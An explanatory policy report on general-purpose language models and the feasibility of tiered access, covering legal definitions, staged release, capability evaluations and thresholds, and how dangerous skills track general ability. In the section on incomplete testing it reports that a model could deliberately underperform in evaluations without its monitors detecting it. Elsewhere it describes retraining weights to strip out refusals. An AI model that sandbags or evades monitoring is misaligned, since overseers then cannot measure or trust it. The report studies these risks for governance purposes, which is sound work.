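# General-purpose language models and the feasibility of tiered access

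## What general-purpose models are and what tiered access asks of them

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind. The same model can draft a letter, translate a contract, debug a program and explain a step in organic chemistry. Tiered access means giving different users different levels of such a model's capability, or of the safeguards around it. For instance, a member of the public might get a version that declines detailed questions about viruses, while a laboratory whose identity and purpose the developer has checked might get one that answers them. The case for tiered access starts from dual use, which means that some knowledge and skills serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, much of what helps someone defend a computer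 network also helps someone else break into it.

Whether tiers can work depends a good deal on what the models are like, and a legal definition is a convenient place to start.

### Three properties in one definition

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition applies regardless of how the developer brings the model to market, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

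None of this is a test that a company could run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough criterion, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They reject a list of required capabilities as infeasible because the abilities and uses of these models vary too widely. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training data, and 10²³ FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of data. The criterion includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

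The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. In its examples, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech meets the compute criterion without being general-purpose, while a smaller model that does a wide range of things well is general-purpose. The EU's recent revisions have kept this approach. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote another definition in the same article of the Act but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

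The definition implies three properties that matter for tiered access. The first is breadth of capability. OpenAI, the American AI company, trained its 2019 model GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that within months people were using it for code completion, grammar correction, poetry, games, chatbots and an experimental medical question-answering system. A narrow model, built for one kind of task or data, gives a developer far less to assess, and withholding it restricts only that kind of use.

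The second property is open-ended use, meaning that the developer does not fix in advance what the model is for. The AI Act accounts for this by applying its rules for general-purpose models regardless of eventual use, whereas its rules for finished AI systems depend on the context of use, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. Narrow models can also be dual use, but someone can usually list their uses. Sometimes the developer can even share a narrow model's outputs without giving anyone access to the model. Shevlane (2022) notes in *Structured Access* that the AI company DeepMind at first gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of COVID-19 protein structures without building an interface to the model. A language model's developer could not do the equivalent because it does not know what people will ask.

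The third property, reusability, means that people can use the model to build other systems. The AI Act's *Recital 97* lists ways a model may reach the market, including direct download, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs, through which outside software sends queries to a model on the developer's servers). It adds that models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. A rival can also train a new model on an existing one's outputs, a technique called distillation. People can copy and retrain a narrow model too, but they mostly get only the one ability it had.

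### What a tier can be attached to

A developer can vary access by model version, giving the public a smaller or deliberately weakened model. It can also keep one model and vary the strictness of its safeguards. These include trained refusals and safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. It can vary access by user, treating a hospital differently from an anonymous account holder. Or it can vary the form of access, letting some people only send queries, others fine-tune the model through an interface, and a few (or everyone) receive the weights, the file of parameters that lets the holder run and alter the model independently.

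Most arrangements mix these. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that gives a government AI safety institute the weights, lets trusted researchers fine-tune through an API and offers the public a chat window. Today's trusted access programmes also combine tiers of users with tiers of safeguards or model versions, since the developer relaxes safeguards for users it has verified or gives them access to a restricted model.

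Some of the four kinds are harder to undo than others. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten a filter overnight or close an account. But once a model's weights are public, people can share them worldwide and the developer cannot recall them, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*. The kinds also affect each other. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until its built-in refusals disappear, so generous access tends to weaken safeguards, whether or not the developer intended it. Kembery and colleagues add that a user with access to one component of a model may be able to extract information about another.

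### From staged release to structured access

The first well-known attempt to limit access to a general-purpose language model relied on releasing smaller versions first. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model came out nine months after the announcement. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" in May, when it revised its original stance.

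OpenAI also tiered access by user. Four academic institutions studied the model before its full release. They included Cornell University, which looked at how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI gave such partners the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface for sampling text from the larger versions, or both.

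*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 in the hope of buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. During the delay, OpenAI and its partners studied how to detect machine-written text. The company also watched online forums, where it found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, though it admitted that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. But OpenAI could not fully control the delay. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results. Other groups had released larger language models by the time the full GPT-2 appeared. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case.

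Shevlane objected to more than the timing of the GPT-2 release. He argued that model size is "a very imprecise method" of control because the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news. He classed the whole exercise as selective disclosure of information, which he thought was basically flawed for dual-use technology because no amount of information lets a user achieve only the good ends. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but held back the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot.

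His alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without possessing it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy. Both are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor traffic, limit the number of queries and change the rules later. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI allowed uses it considered safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane also mentioned briefly that a developer "could offer tiered access for different types of actors".

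A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out the range of options between secrecy and openness. Irene Solaiman had been the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report and was by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her gradient has six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists |
| Gradual or staged | Successive releases over a period of time |
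| Hosted | A simple interface for putting in requests and reading answers |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every component, such as the training data |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data |

The further down the table a system is, the better outsiders can audit and study it, and the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. Solaiman treated open or gated admission as a separate choice, which a developer makes in addition to choosing hosted, API or downloadable access. This separation is useful for thinking about tiers because it means a developer can give two people different levels of access to the same model. She acknowledged that gating is imperfect, since users share passwords and screens, and those who have the weights can send them to someone else. Stability AI, which makes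 image generators, planned to offer Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The levels of access do not form a perfectly orderly gradient. Staged release is a timetable that a developer could apply to any of the other levels. Kembery and colleagues also warn that describing access as a spectrum may lead people to assume that usefulness and risk rise steadily with each step, when a step may matter a great deal for one purpose and hardly at all for another.

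### Six conditions for feasibility

Any company with user logins can set up tiers, but tiered access is feasible only if the tiers keep a dangerous capability mostly among the people the developer has chosen, for long enough to justify the effort, and without taking away much of the model's ordinary usefulness from everyone else. Six conditions would have to hold. They are based on the jobs a tiered regime has to do, not on any law or company policy, and other people could reasonably divide those jobs differently.

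1. Someone can measure the capability, well enough to say which models have it and to what degree.
2. The developer can withhold it without withholding the rest of what the model does.
3. The developer can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.
4. The developer can tell users apart, so that the right people reach the higher tier and others do not.
5. The capability does not leave its tier through reuse, whether by copied weights, by models trained on the outputs or by products built on top.
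6. No unrestricted equivalent arrives too soon.

Breadth mainly affects the first two conditions, because the ability that worries people is one of very many in the same set of parameters. Kembery and Reed want developers to test a model separately under each form of access, because a model that seems harmless in a chat window may do more after fine-tuning. They are probably right, though this would make measurement even harder. Open-ended use makes the third condition difficult to meet, because the developer sees the request but seldom its purpose. Reusability affects the fifth condition.

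The second, third and fourth conditions can partly substitute for one another. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, turn away anyone who hopes to use the model for diagnosis, or admit everyone and block diagnostic questions. Roughly, then, a tiered regime needs conditions 1, 5 and 6, and at least one of 2, 3 and 4.

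The "or" is only approximate, for three reasons. First, some of the fourth condition is always necessary. Even if the public version lacks a capability, someone has to decide who receives the version that has it, although vetting a few hundred laboratories is a much smaller job than vetting every account holder. Second, the safeguards burden different people. Removing the medical text hurts the nursing student who wanted help with revision, a filter hurts people who phrase innocent questions badly, and vetting hurts applicants with incomplete paperwork. Third, the safeguards may fail together. A person who can invent a convincing purpose for a request can perhaps invent one for an application form too, so two mediocre checks may give less protection together than they seem to.

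The other three conditions have no comparable substitutes. A developer that cannot measure a capability can still restrict its model out of caution, but it will then restrict a lot of harmless use. If the weights leak, carefully vetting users no longer protects anything. For the sixth condition, how long the delay must last depends on its purpose. A few months may be plenty to let software maintainers repair flaws before attackers can find them with the same model. But if the aim is to keep the skills for making a biological weapon scarce, there is no obvious date when the restriction would stop being needed.

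## Measuring capability well enough to assign a tier

Before a developer can decide who gets access to a model, it has to find out what the model can do. It usually does this in stages, each taking more work than the last. The first is measuring how much computing went into training, followed by general benchmarks, tests for particular dangerous abilities, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps real people with a harmful task. Someone then compares the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or access limits apply. The early measures work for every model but reveal little about any particular danger. Later stages provide more detail, but only about dangers that someone thought to look for.

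### Training compute as a first filter

Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and attaches extra duties to it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters did not think one number suited every kind of model.

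Recent figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raise a problem for the higher threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the LessWrong forum, backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another commenter there thought the statement left open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

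If the American rule had survived, most of that year's Claude models would have fallen below its threshold. The European threshold probably covers more of them, since a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, is well above it. But Kaplan added that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and it is unclear how close the smaller ones come to the European threshold.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date because, as the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later.

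A compute total also doesn't show how the developer used it. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, but it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern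 that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve testing but a poor way to decide who may use them, because two models with the same compute figure can differ a lot in their ability to, say, break into a bank's servers.

### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

General benchmarks measure what a model does after all its training. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index, which makes it easier to compare models and follow trends, but the index has no natural place to set a threshold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale like Celsius, on which each extra point represents the same increase. A ten-point gain might therefore be trivial in one part of the scale and alarming in another. Even a perfect scale of general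 ability would not show when a model becomes useful to someone building a weapon.

Capability evaluations for specific dangers deal with this directly. They are furthest along in cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. ExploitGym, which OpenAI says was built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with OpenAI and other developers, tests whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full attack. The security firm Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

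These tests are good at detecting that one model is stronger than another, but worse at showing how strong it is. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, yet OpenAI had described the ExploitBench task as harder because V8 has more defences. Perhaps the narrower target is easier to master once a model is good enough. A developer that had run only one of the tests would get a quite different impression of Astra's capability depending on which one it was. The perfect score also means that ExploitBench can't detect the next improvement.

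Scoring can also mislead. In another OpenAI evaluation, a model gets an open-ended instruction to find vulnerabilities in a codebase and earns points for severe findings, working demonstrations and good reports. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A developer that relied on the score alone might have put the model that was more capable at hacking in the less restricted tier.

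GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, succeeded GPT-5.6 Cyber on November 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It also developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. If the ExploitGym runs are comparable, the general-purpose Astra had already overtaken GPT-5.6 Cyber and was about six points short of GPT-6 Cyber, so testing only the cyber models would miss most of the capability.

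A high score on an automated test doesn't establish whether the model would help a person do harm. This gap is wide in biology, because an attacker needs to handle materials as well as information. Studies of human uplift try to measure how much more often people succeed with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices simulate the central steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is the uplift. Such a study can capture things that an automated test misses, such as whether a novice asks the right questions or notices a wrong answer. But it is slow, needs many participants to detect a modest effect, and has to replace the dangerous steps with safe ones that may be easier or harder than the originals.

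The result depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. If its members have other current models, the measured uplift of a new model will be small even when all of the models are dangerous. Anthropic deals with this by defining a novel weapons threshold relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline seems right for deciding whether a capability is dangerous, but a developer deciding whether to withhold it would also want to know the marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere.

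### Thresholds and what they trigger

The large developers publish the thresholds they judge this evidence against. The table lists those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and those in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
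| OpenAI | Critical: the model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well, whatever the plans for release |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Safeguard classifiers with exemptions for trusted users, continual searches for ways around them, security controls |
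| Anthropic | A substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Anthropic | AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage | Published accounts of abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Anthropic | Automation or dramatic acceleration of the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, external review |
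| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, including levels for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Security matched to the level and a reasoned case for safety before outside release |

OpenAI applies its two levels, High and Critical, to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out general rules, but the responses vary by category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that a High rating in self-improvement triggers security controls, while a High rating in biology also triggers safeguards against misuse when the company releases the model. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ratings.

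Anthropic's original policy was more mechanical. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it tied each capability level to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company now says it cannot follow unilaterally. Anthropic also says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy now calls for strong arguments that the risk is low instead of setting a pass mark. This is more honest about the state of the science, but it gives outsiders less to check. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review found a real jump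 in the model's ability to exploit flaws.

OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and Astra was the first model to reach its top level. A model meets the Critical level if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. No ExploitGym percentage corresponds to "many" or "hardened", so people have to judge whether a model meets the level.

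According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Because of this doubt, it isolated test environments, restricted the model's network access, monitored its actions during training and evaluation, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. By the release on September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold.

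OpenAI still released Astra broadly. Android Central reports that the public version was limited to defensive work such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked, and that trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would eventually get more access. GPT-6 Cyber has the same Critical rating but went first to a select group of approved customers. The developer uses the rating to decide how much protection it needs, and the choice of tier depends on which safeguards provide that protection. A measurement error therefore matters most when it leads the developer to think that it needs no special protection.

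### Why breadth leaves testing incomplete

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do, so developers have to choose what to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields of concern. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, because it believes current systems are strongest there and progress is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers quickly. These priorities are sensible, but the evaluations might miss a model that speeds up weapons research before it speeds up AI research.

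The more hazard domains a model covers, the more likely testing is to miss a dangerous ability in at least one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a dangerous ability in each of 20 domains, and the developer's test has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore about 64%, compared with 5% for a narrow model with a single hazard domain. Reducing the broad model's overall chance to 5% would require each test to miss only about one danger in 390.

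Real misses are probably not independent, because a team that uses weak prompts in one domain is likely to use them in others. This raises the chance of catching every danger above 36%, but it also makes it more likely that several will be missed together. A real model will not be dangerous in all 20 domains, but it is optimistic to assume that the developer has thought of all 20.

Even a well-chosen test can underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full ability. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools such as a code editor or a web browser, more computing time, and further training. The effect can be large. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, improved strongly on ExploitGym as the company let them reason more. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason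 step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, even though its testers had complete access to the model. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

After release, many more people start looking for better ways to draw out a model's capabilities. Someone may connect the model to a new tool, or write software that splits an attack into small steps and retries the ones that fail. The system can then do more than it could when it was tested, even though the weights have not changed. A developer that hosts the model can test it again and move it to a stricter tier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its first assessment has to allow for all later elicitation.

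A model may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors and found that it could underperform in evaluations without them detecting it. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it tends to. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low capability when the model can hide its skill, and more testing of the same kind would not fix this.

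### Showing a danger and ruling one out

One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but failures can't rule it out, however many there are, because the next prompt, tool or attempt might succeed. This is the main reason measurement is easier to use for restricting a model than for clearing it.

Failures still provide evidence, but it takes many of them to rule out a low success rate. If a model fails a task in 60 out of 60 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, since a model with that rate would fail all 60 trials nearly 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight failures, and at that rate 100 attempts would still have a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one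 success.

A small success rate is more worrying when the attacker can tell which attempts worked. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't, and failed attempts may use only computing time. A novice with 100 different recipes for growing a virus, of which five would work, is in a much worse position, because each trial takes materials and days of work, and a bad result may not reveal what went wrong. A small success rate in a test should therefore count for more in cybersecurity than in biology, unless the model can also help the novice tell good recipes from bad ones.

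Failures become rarer as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for AI research at the time, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In response, it decided to publish sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5. OpenAI acted similarly with Astra, tightening security on a judgment of "cannot rule out".

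Developers who treat an open question as a crossed threshold are being cautious, and tiered access reduces what is lost when they are wrong. If they could only release a model or shelve it, every false alarm would deny the public the whole model. With tiers, most users lose one set of functions while the developer keeps testing. This caution only helps in domains where someone has raised the question. As models get better at everything, developers will be able to rule out less and less, so more functions will be restricted by default. The first condition for feasibility therefore holds in a weak form, since developers can often tell that a capability needs protection but can seldom certify that one does not.

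### What outside evaluators need

Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models, which is one reason for outsiders to test the models too. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get too little access to do this well. Their main concern is false negatives, where tests miss dangerous abilities. They also expect better access to reduce false alarms, since evaluators with more time and context can repeat their tests.

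They divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from black-box testing, in which evaluators send queries and read answers, to white-box testing, in which they can inspect its internal workings and fine-tune it. The information includes the model's training data, the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some assessments run for more than 20 working days.

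Evaluators who must use the public product are in the worst position. The safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and query limits may prevent statistically meaningful results. Sixty trials are too few to exclude a 5% success rate, and a strict quota may not allow even that many. Black-box testing becomes much more useful if the company provides a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals, and switches off the classifiers. Fine-tuning can reveal even more of what the model can do.

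Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

| Level | Model access and information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some access to internal workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
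| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They propose the levels as an interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms.

Deeper access for evaluators carries its own risks. A helpful-only version of a model with Critical cyber abilities would be among the most useful things an attacker could steal, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse it. Probabilities from the model can also help someone work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, legal agreements and interfaces that let evaluators study the model's internal workings without receiving its weights. That seems plausible for a handful of organisations. OpenAI promised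 to give its outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work on Astra.

Assigning a tier is a release decision that depends on test results, so this scheme suggests AL3. A company that gives its evaluators only a few days of black-box access is giving them much less than they need to support that decision.

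## How closely dangerous abilities follow general ability

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model needs a way to withhold it without withholding the model's other abilities. This can be hard when the dangerous capability depends on general skills. To break into a computer, a model has to read code, notice what the programmer overlooked and follow a plan over many steps, and it needs much the same skills to write good software. If hacking skill rises with general skill, limiting one also limits the other, and people in the lower tier get a model that is worse at everything. Shevlane made this complaint about the small versions of GPT-2. But if a developer can limit hacking skill separately, it could give the public a model that is excellent at most things and mediocre at hacking.

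### The one-factor model

Psychologists have long described human abilities that rise together by supposing that one general ability lies behind them, and researchers now apply the same idea to AI benchmarks. In the one-factor model, an AI model's score on a test is:

score = constant + loading × general ability + remainder

The score of AI model i on test j is sᵢⱼ = cⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ. The constant cⱼ reflects how easy the test is. General ability, gᵢ, is a single number for each AI model, the same on every test. The loading λⱼ is how much the score on test j rises when general ability rises, and the remainder eᵢⱼ covers everything else, such as special training, gaps in knowledge and luck. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this with the assumption that each test measures a separate ability unrelated to all the others.

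If scores and general ability both have a variance of 1, and the remainder is unrelated to general ability, then the loading λ equals the correlation between the score and general ability, and the variance of the scores is λ² plus the variance of the remainder. With a correlation of 0.9, general ability accounts for 81% of the variance and the remainder for 19%. The standard deviation of the remainder is √0.19, or about 0.44, so among AI models of equal general ability, the standard deviation of hacking scores would still be about 44% of what it is among all models.

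It would be hard to cap hacking skill without also withholding most of the generally capable models. If both abilities follow a bell curve, a rule that withheld every model with above-average hacking skill would also withhold about 86% of the models with above-average general ability. If the abilities were unrelated, it would withhold 50% of them.

### What benchmark scores have in common

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared general ability with dangerous knowledge directly. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. This sum captured 70.8% of the variance, and they used it as each model's general capability score.

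They compared this score with results on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports them as negative because it scores more hazardous knowledge as less safe.) Squaring them suggests that general capability accounted for between 66% and 77% of the variation in the models' rankings. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had only a weak negative correlation with general capability, between −0.28 and −0.43. Models therefore seem to gain dangerous knowledge along with general knowledge, but whether they reveal it depends more on how developers trained them to behave.

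This evidence is old by the field's standards, and WMDP tests what a model knows, not what it can do. Later studies cover newer models but mostly ordinary benchmarks, so they show how strong the general factor is without showing how closely dangerous skills follow it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component captured about half the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% for a set of frontier models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found strong positive correlations, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The studies used different tests and methods, so the differences between the percentages probably don't mean much.

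Epoch AI also calculated correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. In the one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so 0.73 corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.85. Something other than general ability would then account for 27% of the variance in scores on a typical test.

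All these figures depend on which AI models the researchers include. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks tend to be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. Someone assigning tiers is more interested in models released a few months apart. If the correlation is 0.9 across all models, then, other things being equal, it is about 0.72 within a group whose general ability varies half as much and about 0.46 within a group that varies a quarter as much. Two current models from rival companies could therefore differ a good deal in hacking skill, even though hacking skill has closely followed general ability over the years.

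Noisy tests make the correlation between dangerous abilities and general ability look weaker than it is. If 10% of the variance on each of two tests is random error, an observed correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.89. Part of the variance that general ability seems to leave unexplained is therefore test error rather than dangerous skill that a developer could remove.

### Hacking and biology scores in 2026

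The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks, based on work by METR, a research non-profit. The similar rates are consistent with hacking ability following general programming skill. But the hacking estimate is not very stable, since three months earlier AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

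The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside several American models. The table gives some of the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests but left their trained refusals in place.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
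|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2's hacking ability seems roughly in line with its general ability. Its ExploitBench score is well under half of Mythos Preview's, but the PortBench row shows that it is also far behind on ordinary software work. The two models score nearly the same on science questions, though that test is probably too easy by now to separate them. CAISI's combined measures place GLM-5.2's overall ability near that of a model released in December 2025 and its hacking ability near that of one released in February 2026, which is a small difference.

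GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are a better example of models that match on some abilities but differ on another. They score about the same on PortBench, and GPT-5.5's small lead on the hacking puzzles could be chance, but Mythos Preview scores 16.5 points higher on ExploitBench. Developing exploits seems to take more than general programming skill and skill at other kinds of hacking.

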